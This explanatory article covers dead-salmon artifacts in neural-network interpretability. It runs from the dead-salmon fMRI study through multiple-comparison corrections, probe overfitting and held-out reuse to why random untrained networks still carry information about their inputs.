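# Dead-salmon artifacts in interpretability: convincing explanations from random neural networks

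## The salmon scan and its counterpart in neural networks

In research on artificial neural networks, a dead-salmon artifact is an explanation that looks convincing but describes something that isn't there. The name comes from a brain scan of a dead salmon. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, represent or do. Several of their methods also give plausible answers for networks whose internal numbers were set at random and which have never learned anything. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and editing their internal mechanisms. A method that gives the same sort of answer whether or not there is anything to find is a poor basis for either.

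### The scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, while a subject does a task. The analyst then tests whether the signal in each voxel differs between task and rest. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) used this procedure on one dead salmon and described the experiment in a conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations, in ten-second blocks separated by twelve seconds of rest, and asked it to determine what emotion the person in each photograph must have been feeling.

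They searched 8,064 voxels. A voxel counted as active if its test gave p < 0.001, meaning that a voxel with no real response had less than one chance in a thousand of passing, and if it belonged to a group of at least three. Sixteen voxels were significant. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the fish's brain cavity. Chance alone would let through about eight of 8,064 voxels at that threshold, and sixteen is less odd than it looks, because the usual smoothing of the images makes neighbouring voxels resemble each other and so false positives arrive in clumps. (The figure of 130,000 voxels in the same poster is the size of a typical fMRI volume, not of the salmon search.)

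Bennett and colleagues then repeated the test with two standard corrections for the number of voxels searched. One limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, and the other limits the chance of any false finding. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even when they relaxed the limit from the usual 5% to 25%. Bennett, Baird and colleagues later published a journal article under almost the same title. It differs from the poster on some details of the task, such as the number of photographs (48 instead of 15), but reports the same threshold, cluster and result after correction.

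The location of the false positives mattered as much as their number. Bennett had expected some false positives when he ran the fish data through his usual software in early 2008. In a recollection that Emily Murphy quoted in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, he wrote that he was floored to find three significant voxels together along the midline of the salmon's brain. In a living person, a cluster in such an anatomically plausible place would have looked like a real finding.

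Uncorrected analyses were common in brain imaging at the time. Of 260 fMRI studies from 2008 that Bennett and colleagues checked in the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 corrected for multiple comparisons; at one conference poster session, 9 of 42 did. Later work found other problems. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) ran three million random analyses on scans of resting people and found that a common way of judging clusters was invalid at its nominal 5% error rate. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same data and nine hypotheses. Each team used a different workflow, and the results varied considerably. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols made a rough estimate that 13,000 published fMRI papers had not corrected for multiple comparisons at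 all. He did not think that readers should discard them wholesale, since a strong effect can hold up even if the threshold was too lenient.

### Weights, activations, probes and features

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives 4 and 1 computes 2 − 1, so its activation is 1. The activations of a layer form a vector (an ordered list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per unit), which the next layer takes as its input. A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment, and its layers then process these embeddings.

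Developers first set a network's weights to small random numbers, often drawn from a bell curve. This step is called random initialisation. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the network's errors on example data. Whatever the network learns is in the difference between the random starting weights and the final ones. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

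Here, a random network is one whose weights are random, either because it was never trained or because its trained weights were replaced with random ones. It has the same layers and connections as its trained counterpart. It accepts the same inputs and produces activations and outputs for all of them, but the outputs are useless.

Some researchers start with a concept and look for a place in the network that corresponds to it. They usually use a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the concept from the network's activations. To probe for sentiment, for example, a researcher might feed the network a thousand film reviews, record one layer's activations for each, and fit a weighted sum of those activations that separates positive reviews from negative ones. If the probe does better than chance on reviews it has not seen, the layer's activations contain information about sentiment.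 The probe has its own weights, which are trained even if the network is not.

Other investigators start from the network, break it into parts and ask what each part does. Single units turn out to be poor parts, because many respond to several unrelated things at once. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild the network's activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In symbols, it approximates an activation vector *h* as

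*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where the *d*'s are the directions in the dictionary and nearly all of the *f*'s are zero for any given input. One entry of the dictionary, together with the number that indicates how active it is, is a latent. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding *h* accurately with few active latents. It does not reward latents for meaning anything to a person. The meaning comes afterwards, when a researcher or, more often now, a language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a verbal label for it, such as "references to court proceedings". Researchers usually call a latent with such a label a feature.

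### What counts as a dead salmon

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper that they have since revised, brought the fish into this field. One of their own experiments makes the parallel plain. They took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained linear probes on each of its layers to predict whether a film review was positive. Against random guessing, every layer did well, with large effects. They then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Against that comparison, none of the trained model's layers stood out to a statistically significant degree, though the gap did widen in the later layers. So the accuracy that would ordinarily support a sentence like "BERT represents sentiment in layer 4" was not clearly different from the accuracy available in a network that had never read a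 word. (This is some way short of proof that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The probes used 1,000 sentences, and a test can miss a modest difference.)

Méloux and colleagues use "dead-salmon artifact" narrowly, to mean an explanation that a full analysis pipeline returns for a system that investigators know lacks the mechanism described. The full pipeline covers every step through to the finding that someone would publish, including thresholds, so one stray correlation in a random network doesn't qualify. Investigators must also know that the mechanism is absent without relying on the method under test, as they did in the salmon study because the fish was dead.

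Interpretability illusions are a wider class than dead-salmon artifacts, covering convincing misreadings of any network, including trained ones with many learned mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that individual neurons in the trained BERT could appear to encode a concept when they did not. They also cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that replacing part of a trained network's activations can change its behaviour by activating a pathway the network does not normally use, which makes the replaced part look responsible for something it isn't. Exposing such an illusion takes investigation because nobody knows the right reading beforehand, whereas the setup of a dead-salmon test makes the error certain.

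### Four ways for an explanation to go wrong

To sort the failures, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, one that has to predict the answers to questions about it. A question might be what the network outputs for a given sentence, or what it would output if somebody forced a certain unit to zero. The investigator chooses which questions matter and how much, which explanations are admissible, and a measure *D* of how far a prediction is from the truth. The error of an explanation *e* is then

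*L*(*e*) = the average, over questions *q*, of *D*(the network's actual answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts)

and the best explanation is the one with the smallest *L*.

Estimation error arises because investigators cannot compute that average over all questions and all inputs, so they work from a sample. The explanation that fits the sample best may fit the rest badly. For example, a unit may seem to respond to dogs in a set of twenty pictures but to nothing in particular in a set of two thousand. The salmon's sixteen voxels are an example of this error, made worse by the number of places searched.

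Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation has a large *L*. For example, if a network stores a concept along a curve, an investigator who looks only for straight directions will still find a best one, but it will explain little. Méloux and colleagues suggest measuring this remaining error as a way to pursue the long argument over the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions in activation space.

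Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations reach the same smallest error, so a method that reports one of them has in effect picked it arbitrarily. Méloux and colleagues give a small example. An input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting *B* to 0 tests whether *A* alone explains the behaviour, and the output still equals *X*. The same is true for *B* alone and for both together, so three explanations fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally small and swapping them leaves the network unchanged. More data of the same sort doesn't help either.

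Intervening on the network can distinguish between the explanations. Forcing *A* to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the explanation that contains only *B* predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the explanation that contains only *A* in the same way, which leaves only the pair. Giving part of a network the activation it would have had on another input is called an interchange intervention. It works here because it is obvious which two nodes to try. In a large network, finding the interventions that distinguish between explanations is an unsolved problem, as Méloux and colleagues concede.

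The remaining failure is a mismatch between what the investigator measures and claims. Probe accuracy measures whether a concept can be read off a layer's activations. High accuracy doesn't show that the network *uses* the concept to produce its output, so an investigator who concludes this is making an untested claim. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't fix the mismatch, because the existing ones may already be accurate.

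Méloux and colleagues go further, arguing that non-identifiability is the common cause of the field's problems. This explanation fits searches for circuits (subsets of a network's parts that suffice for some behaviour), where redundant pathways like *A* and *B* cause real difficulty. It fits the original salmon scan poorly, because a routine correction removed every active voxel, and no correction of that kind can choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. The problem with the BERT probes looks more like a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. The probes did find information about sentiment, and the error would be to attribute all of it to BERT's training.

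### Why test on a network that has learned nothing

Researchers have no ground truth for what a trained network has learned. If a probe finds sentiment in layer 4, or an SAE yields a latent for court proceedings, they can check the finding only against other findings, most of which come from similar methods. A network with random weights has learned nothing about court proceedings or anything else in the world, because no training has shaped its weights. Anyone who concludes that it has learned such a thing is therefore wrong, and researchers can know this without first working out what the network is doing.

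The test is also easier to repeat with random networks than with salmon. Murphy remarked that Bennett and colleagues had just one fish. Anyone can generate a hundred random copies of a network, give them the same inputs as the trained one, run the same analysis, and see how much the results vary.

Unlike the salmon, which took in nothing from the photographs, a random network receives the review or the picture, and its layers pass along much of that information. Sentiment may therefore be readable from one of its layers, even though the network cannot have learned to represent it.

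When a method labels both trained and random networks, its labels for the trained network are weak evidence, though they aren't necessarily false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipeline produced persuasive labels for 85 of every 100 latents in a trained network and 80 of every 100 in a random one. A persuasive label would then be only about 1.06 times as likely for a latent in the trained network as for one in the random network, and someone shown a single labelled latent could hardly tell which network it came from.

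## Theory: how many false findings a search produces

An investigator who looks in enough places will find something, even in a network that has learned nothing. Suppose that someone tests each of *m* units for a response to a concept, and that no unit has one. Each test has a significance level α, the probability that a unit with no real response passes anyway. On average, *m*α units then pass. If the tests are independent of each other, the probability that every unit fails is (1 − α)ᵐ, so

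probability of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

For 100 units at the customary α of 0.05, this means five false positives on average and a 99.4% chance of at least one. For 10,000 units, the average is about 500, give or take 45, and at least one is practically certain. At the stricter level of 0.001 used in the salmon scan, 100 units have only a 10% chance of producing any false positive, but 10,000 units still produce about ten.

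### The best match among many noise units

Papers tend to feature the strongest match, so it matters how strong the best of many accidental matches can be. The strength of a match is usually measured by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship. In a finite sample, a noise unit's correlation with a concept varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. For 300 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.058.

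The chance that one noise unit's correlation exceeds some value *c*, in either direction, is at most about exp(−*nc*²/2). So among *m* units, roughly *m* · exp(−*nc*²/2) exceed *c*. That number drops to one at

*c* ≈ √(2 ln *m* / *n*)

which is therefore about the size of the best chance correlation. With 10,000 units and 300 examples it comes to √(18.4/300), or about 0.25. With 73,728 units (24 layers of 3,072, say) and 10,000 examples it comes to √(22.4/10,000), or about 0.05.

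*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the full distribution of the best correlation. For many independent noise units, *n* times the square of this correlation is close to 2 ln *m* − ln ln *m*, plus a random amount whose distribution doesn't depend on *m* or *n*. The ln ln *m* term lowers the typical value in the 300-example case from 0.25 to about 0.23, so the short formula is slightly too high. The short formula also requires *n* to be much larger than ln *m*. For 10,000 units and ten examples, it gives 1.36, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

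More data make spurious correlations smaller for a geometric reason. A unit's activations over *n* examples form a direction in a space of about *n* dimensions, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the concept's. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) treats the smallest angle among random points as a measure of the largest spurious correlation. When *n* is large, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular, so a close match by chance is unlikely.

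The best correlation that chance produces depends on the number of units only through its logarithm, so it rises slowly as more units are searched. With 300 examples, going from 10,000 units to 100 million raises it only from 0.25 to 0.35. Quadrupling the number of examples halves it. A correlation of 0.25 is therefore about what the best of 10,000 noise units would show over 300 examples, but it is far more than chance would produce over 10,000 examples. If a random network still gives strong matches on a data set of that size, they must have another cause.

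Noise can produce higher correlations when the investigator may combine units. Fan and colleagues showed that each further unit in the best combination adds nearly as much to the squared correlation as the one before. By their approximation, the best ten of 10,000 noise units would together reach a correlation of about 0.65 over 300 examples. In their genetics example, with data on 90 people and 47,292 measurements of gene activity, a standard selection method picked 25 measurements whose weighted sum had a correlation of 0.92 with the activity of one chosen gene. The short formula gives 0.49 for the best single noise variable in such a search, but the fair comparison for 0.92 is the best combination of 25 noise variables.

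### When units resemble each other

All of this assumes that units are independent, but units in a network often respond alike. In the extreme case of 10,000 exact copies of one noise unit, tested at 0.05, the average number of false positives is still 500, but 95% of the time no unit passes, and 5% of the time all 10,000 do.

Real networks fall in between, with fewer separate accidents that each appear in more units. An investigator who finds forty units in one layer that track a concept may take each as confirming the others, even though all forty could result from the same accident. *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion* (2022) describes this effect as extra variance in the share of false findings, which disappears when the tests are independent.

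Correlation between units also weakens the best match expected by chance, because there are effectively fewer units to choose from. The reduction is usually modest, again because of the logarithm. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 noise variables, first all independent and then with a correlation of 0.8 among 500 of them, and judged that the correlation did not affect the distribution of the best match very strongly.

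### Fitting is also a search

A probe looks for the best weighted sum of all the units in a layer, which amounts to searching every direction in the layer's activation space at once rather than testing units one at a time. A theorem in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) implies that a linear classifier like this can separate *any* labelling of *n* points, provided that *n* is no larger than the number of dimensions and the points are in general position (meaning no special alignment, such as three on one line).

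A small case shows what this means. With three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, there are eight ways to colour each of them red or blue, and for every one of the eight a straight line can separate the colours. With four points, a line can manage only 14 of the 16 colourings. (A line that need not pass through a fixed origin gains one extra dimension, which is why three points are safe on a two-dimensional sheet.)

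BERT's layers have 768 dimensions. If an investigator has 300 sentences labeled by sentiment and wants a weighted sum of activations that equals +1 or −1 according to each sentence's label, each sentence gives one equation. These 300 equations with 768 unknown weights have a solution whatever the labels are, so the investigator could fit even coin flips perfectly.

A linear classifier can still fit most labellings perfectly with somewhat more than 768 sentences. Cover put its capacity at twice the number of dimensions, here 1,536 sentences, where it can separate half of all labellings. By an approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, nearly all labellings of 1,000 sentences are separable, but almost no labellings of 2,000 are. Real activations may occupy fewer dimensions than the layer has, which would lower these numbers. But at the sample sizes common in probing,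 accuracy on the sentences used for fitting is almost worthless as evidence.

### Held-out data and their reuse

The standard remedy is to set some examples aside before fitting the probe and score it only on those. A probe that perfectly fits 300 labels set by coin flips will get about half of the next 300 right, because those labels were not used to fit it.

This protection weakens once the investigator uses the held-out scores to choose between probes, because the choice then depends on the held-out labels even though no probe was trained on them. On 100 held-out examples, a useless probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of five points. Someone who tries 100 independent useless probes and reports the best will typically report about 62%.

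Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a less obvious version of this mistake in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated random labels and 10,000 noise variables for 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 held-out examples. Their imagined analyst keeps a variable only if its correlation with the label has the same sign and a size of at least 1/√*n* in both sets. Although the analyst checks every variable on held-out data, about 500 pass by luck. The analyst then lets 500 of them vote on each example and measures the vote's accuracy on the same held-out set.

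Accuracy was over 63% on both the training and the held-out data, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. The individual correlations are tiny, averaging about 0.015 in the held-out set, but the selection kept only those that help the classifier, and 500 small effects in the same direction add up. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the held-out role among parts of the data, would not have solved the problem, because the same data would still be used both to select variables and to judge the final classifier.

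A fresh data set for the final test does solve the problem. Where that is too expensive, Dwork and colleagues offer an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If a result from the training data roughly agrees with the held-out data, the algorithm returns the training result. If not, it returns the held-out value with some noise added. The analyst learns so little about the held-out set that it stays usable for many rounds. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

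### Correcting for the number of tests

An investigator who knows how many tests were run can easily correct for them with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level α by the number of tests *m*. Testing at level α/*m* keeps the expected number of false positives at or below α, so the probability of getting any is also at most α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

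Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, thought this needlessly strict for many purposes. Somebody screening chemicals for a new drug can live with a few false leads if most of the leads are good. They proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead. Their procedure sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *i* at which

*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (*i*/*m*) · *q*

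where *q* is the share of false findings that the investigator will accept. Everything up to that rank counts as a finding.

They illustrated it with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, which included 15 comparisons of how patients fared after treatment. Nine had *p*-values under 0.05:

| Rank | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
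| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0033 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0033 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0033 | 0.0300 |

Without correction, an investigator would report all nine. The Bonferroni correction leaves three, which concern allergic reactions and bleeding. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves those three and the difference in deaths, which the trial's report had presented as significant without correction.

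The sliding limit keeps the estimated share of false findings within 5%. At a cut-off of 0.0095, 15 useless comparisons would produce 15 × 0.0095, or 0.1425, false findings on average. Four comparisons pass, so the estimated false share is 0.1425/4, or 3.6%. Raising the cut-off to 0.0201 admits a fifth comparison but increases the estimate to 6%, which is over the limit.

In a system with nothing to find, the two corrections give the same protection. Every finding there is false, so the false share is 100% whenever anything passes, and keeping its average to 5% or less means finding nothing at least 95% of the time. The corrections differ when units are correlated. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Bonferroni's guarantee still holds under correlation, but the correction becomes stricter than necessary. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) proves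 that, for a common type of positively correlated test, Bonferroni's actual chance of any false positive falls towards zero as tests are added, even though the investigator was prepared to accept 5%.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a search miss more real effects. With 300 examples, a single unit needs a correlation of about 0.11 to reach *p* < 0.05. If the unit is one of 10,000 tested and the investigator applies a Bonferroni correction, it needs about 0.26, so a real correlation of 0.2 will usually be missed. When effects are large, the choice of correction hardly matters. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of neural representations, compared several corrections and got nearly the same results from each, because the *p*-values that passed were several orders of magnitude smaller than those that didn't.

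### Searches that nobody counts

Both corrections depend on *m*, and Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the investigator has fixed the list of hypotheses in advance. Interpretability researchers seldom do so. Suppose a paper reports probes on 12 layers and corrects for 12 tests, so each needs a p-value below 0.05/12. But the researchers first tried five token positions (which word's activations to use), four prompt wordings and three measures of success, and kept the combination that looked best. They therefore ran 12 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 tests. At the paper's corrected threshold, 720 independent tests with no real effect to find would yield three false positives on average, and at least one with a probability of 95%.

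These tests would overlap a lot, so the true probability is lower, though probably still far above the 5% that a reader would assume. The count should also include concepts, because checking each of 10,000 units against 100 concepts involves a million comparisons.

The problem can arise even if the investigator doesn't run all 720 analyses. If a disappointing result at one token position leads the investigator to try another, the number of tests depends on the data, and no fixed *m* describes the search. The strength of a match is more robust to this than its *p*-value. Making a search over 9,216 units 60 times larger raises the best chance correlation over 300 examples only from 0.25 to 0.30, so a correlation of 0.6 for a single unit would be hard to explain by unreported searching.

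### A random BERT and 300 film reviews

Méloux and colleagues demonstrate much of this at once. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights and averaged each layer's activations over the words of each sentence. They then broke each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested every component for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. They charted the results and coloured the cell of each component with *p* < 0.05. Some cells are coloured, and with a suitable caption the chart could pass for a map of where BERT handles sentiment.

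A cell in the chart was coloured if its correlation reached 0.11. If the chart had 50 components for each of 12 layers, chance alone would colour about 30 of the 600 cells, and the strongest correlation would be around 0.2. Since neighbouring layers share much of their content, one chance correlation could also colour several cells in a row and look like a component that persists through the network. Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, to imitate the salmon scan, and they don't expect these correlations to survive either Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

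They also trained a simple probe on the same random activations, and it predicted sentiment better than guessing under cross-validation. This result is harder to explain by search. With 300 sentences, the best of 12 useless layers would score about 55%, and with more sentences that score would fall closer to 50%. But in the larger experiment, with 1,000 sentences, some random copies did about as well as the trained BERT. Correcting for the number of tests can't remove this accuracy, because the probe is using real information about the reviews.

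## Theory: why random networks carry real information about their input

The probe found inherited structure in the random BERT, meaning information about a concept that is already in the input and survives random layers. Unlike a chance match, inherited structure doesn't shrink as the data grow. If a probe on a random network classifies sentiment correctly 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, that advantage is about six standard deviations on 1,000 held-out reviews and twenty on 10,000. With enough reviews, the result will pass any significance threshold.

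### Different inputs stay different

A random network's weights stay fixed after initialization, so each layer always gives the same output for the same input. A layer completely erases the difference between two inputs only if it gives both the same output.

A single unit that turns negative sums into zero often erases differences between inputs, because it gives the same output for every input with a negative sum. A whole layer rarely does, because its units are rarely all zero at once. If weights are as likely to be positive as negative, each unit has an even chance of being zero for a given input. Twenty units are then all zero in about one in a million random draws of the weights, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of units.

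*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved a much stronger result for entire decoder-only transformers, the design behind most text-generating models. If the weights come from a bell curve, or any other distribution with a density, two different prompts give different activation vectors at their last word with probability one.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. In a network built from smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Exceptions have to be created deliberately, for example by giving two words exactly the same embedding.

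They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a layer's activations. At each position, it uses a copy of the network's weights to try candidate words until one reproduces the observed activations. A probe uses only the activations, and usually just takes a weighted sum of them, so besides being distinct, the vectors must be close together for similar reviews and far apart for different ones.

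### Random projections

The simplest case is a layer that only multiplies its input by a square matrix of random numbers. Such a matrix is invertible with probability one, so a linear probe can recover from the output exactly what it could recover from the input, using different weights.

A random layer with fewer units than inputs loses some information but approximately preserves the distances between data points. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, any *N* points can be mapped linearly into a space whose dimension is proportional to ln *N* / ε², regardless of their original dimension, while changing every squared distance between them by at most a fraction ε. A suitably scaled random matrix is very likely to be such a map, because each output gives an independent noisy estimate of the distance between two points, and the noise averages out over many outputs.

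For example, suppose each of 1,000 film reviews is a list of 30,000 word counts, one for each word in a vocabulary. A random matrix turns each list into 768 numbers, the width of a BERT layer. The distance between two reviews typically changes by 2 or 3%, and the probability that all 499,500 pairwise distances stay within 15% of their original values is at least 96%. For a million reviews, the same guarantee would require only about 1,400 numbers per review.

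This is close to what happened in the random BERT. Averaging the random embeddings of a review's words, before any layer has processed them, is the same as multiplying the review's word frequencies by a random matrix. Those frequencies contain a good deal of information about whether the review is positive.

A random projection can still lose a weak signal. Suppose a set of word weights separates positive from negative reviews, and its cosine with a typical positive review is 0.1. Projecting to 768 dimensions changes that cosine by about 0.036, so the same weights, projected along with the reviews, would put about three such reviews in 1,000 on the wrong side. If the cosine were 0.02, they would misclassify 29%, although a probe fitted to the projected reviews might do better.

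### Random features

Random layers can also make a concept easier to read with a weighted sum. Suppose a network receives two numbers for each review: +1 for "good" or −1 for "bad", and +1 for a plain statement or −1 for a negated one. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. "Good" and "not bad" have opposite inputs, so their scores under any weighted sum average zero. The same is true of "bad" and "not good", so no cut-off can have both positive phrases above it and both negative ones below.

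Now add two units that turn negative sums into zero, one with weights 0.8 and 0.6 and the other with weights −0.5 and −0.9:

| Phrase | Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Sum of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1, +1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| not bad | −1, −1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| not good | +1, −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| bad | −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 1 now separates the positive phrases from the negative ones. Two random units won't always be enough for this, but a layer with many random units almost certainly contains a combination that is. Only the weights of the final sum need training.

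In 2007, Rahimi and Recht turned this into a practical method in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. Kernel machines classify a new example by its similarity to training examples. They can draw curved boundaries between classes but are slow on large data sets. To speed them up, Rahimi and Recht multiplied each input by random weights, passed the results through sines and cosines, and fitted a weighted sum of these random features. The dot product of two examples' feature vectors approximates their similarity. With *D* random directions, the probability that the approximation for a given pair is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−*D*ε²/2). For 1,000 directions and an error of 0.1, this bound is 1.3%.

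On a data set of 32,000 examples, 500 of these features gave a test error of 14.9%, against 15.1% for an exact kernel machine. On another data set of 522,000 examples, 5,000 features gave an error of 11.6%, against 2.2% for the exact machine. Features based on random grids matched the 2.2%, so accuracy depends on the kind of random function as well as the number of features.

Fitting a linear probe to a random, untrained layer is the same procedure with a different random function. The probe may therefore outperform a linear probe on the raw input.

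### One word in a random transformer

When a transformer with random weights, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers processes the word "trainers", it first looks up the word's embedding, *e*. This vector is random and has no particular relation to the embeddings of "sneakers" or "coaches", but it is the same every time the word occurs.

Each layer then adds two updates to the vector. One comes from attention, which mixes in information from other words, and the other from a small network that processes each position separately. Because the layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, the original embedding has a direct route through the network, known as the residual path. Leaving aside the steps that rescale the vector, the result after 12 layers is

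*h* = *e* + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₂₄

If the updates have the same length as *e* and point in unrelated directions, the cosine between *h* and *e* is 1/√25, or 0.2. The cosine between *h* and the embedding of an unrelated word would typically be about 0.036, and the largest among 50,000 unrelated words would be about 0.17. A detector that uses *e* as its weights would therefore usually pick out "trainers" at the last layer.

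If the updates were three times as long, the cosine would fall to about 0.07, and this detector would work badly. A trained probe could still do well, because the updates depend on the word. An SAE can also pick up the word's consistent direction. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), one latent at layer 12 of an untrained transformer was most active on "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes.

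That latent tracks a word regardless of its meaning. A sentiment probe on a fully random network is similarly limited, because the random embeddings don't relate "dreadful" to "awful". The probe has to learn which words are negative from its own labelled examples, and it can infer almost nothing from a word that never occurs in them.

When researchers keep a trained model's embeddings and randomise only the layers above them, the network keeps the relations between words that the embeddings learned in training. Méloux and colleagues did this with Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probes accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates at the embeddings, and still about 38% after all the random layers.

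A word remains detectable only if its embedding is consistent, whether or not that embedding was trained. Drawing a fresh random vector at each occurrence gives "trainers" one vector in the first sentence and an unrelated one in the next, so the vectors carry no information about which word was there. Heap and colleagues used this as a control, and auto-interpretability scores (how well a latent's verbal label predicts where it is active) fell to near chance. They kept the trained layers in this control, but those layers could not restore the lost information.

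### Preserving sparse structure or amplifying it

To find interpretable latents, an SAE needs activations that contain readable information and that it can rebuild from a few directions at a time. Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a random network's activations could be rebuilt this way. The first is that language already has a sparse structure, with only a few of many possible features present at once, and random layers preserve it. The second is that random layers amplify this structure, or even introduce it where the input had none.

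A short calculation supports preservation. Let *z* be a long list of features, nearly all zero, and let a matrix *D* compress it into a shorter vector *x* = *Dz*. If a random layer multiplies *x* by a matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

This is the same sparse list, compressed by a different matrix. Each feature has a new direction, but still only a few are active at a time.

Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also ran a simulation. They generated 10,000 data points from 512 features with random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five features active in each point. They passed the points through a two-layer network with random weights and trained SAEs on the network's inputs and outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and spread.

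SAEs with suitable settings recovered the original feature directions almost perfectly from the inputs. They also needed much less latent activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise equally well. On the random network's outputs, the sparse data had only a slight advantage. These outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input, which supports amplification. Similarly, SAEs could represent real word vectors more sparsely after a random network had processed them.

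The simulation does not settle which hypothesis explains the results for random transformers, and Heap and colleagues leave that to future work. Their network had no attention or residual path. They also had no known directions to compare with, so they couldn't check whether SAEs recovered the 512 features from the outputs and used sparse reconstruction as a proxy. It is a weak proxy, because noise inputs contained no such features but produced outputs that were almost as sparse.

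Amplification alone also can't explain why latents have accurate verbal labels. A label such as "the word 'papers'" can predict a latent's activity only if the activity depends on the text. Random layers may make this dependence easier for an SAE to find, but the information about the text has to come from the input.

### The data-processing inequality

The data-processing inequality states this limit exactly. The mutual information between two quantities, written *I*, is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let *T* be a concept such as sentiment, *S* the text, and *R* the activations that a network computes from the text. Then

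*I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*)

If half of all reviews are positive, a review's sentiment has one bit of uncertainty. If the text determines the sentiment, the text contains one bit of information about it, and no layer of a network, trained or random, can contain more.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the two sides are equal if every text gives unique activations. The text can then, in principle, be recovered from the activations, and because recovering it is also a form of processing, the inequality holds in the other direction too. They applied this argument to BERT and noted that even embeddings drawn at random from a normal distribution would be unique. A trained network, a random one and the plain text therefore all contain the same information about sentiment, and a perfect probe would score the same on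 all three. They concluded that a perfect probe can reveal something about language but nothing about the network.

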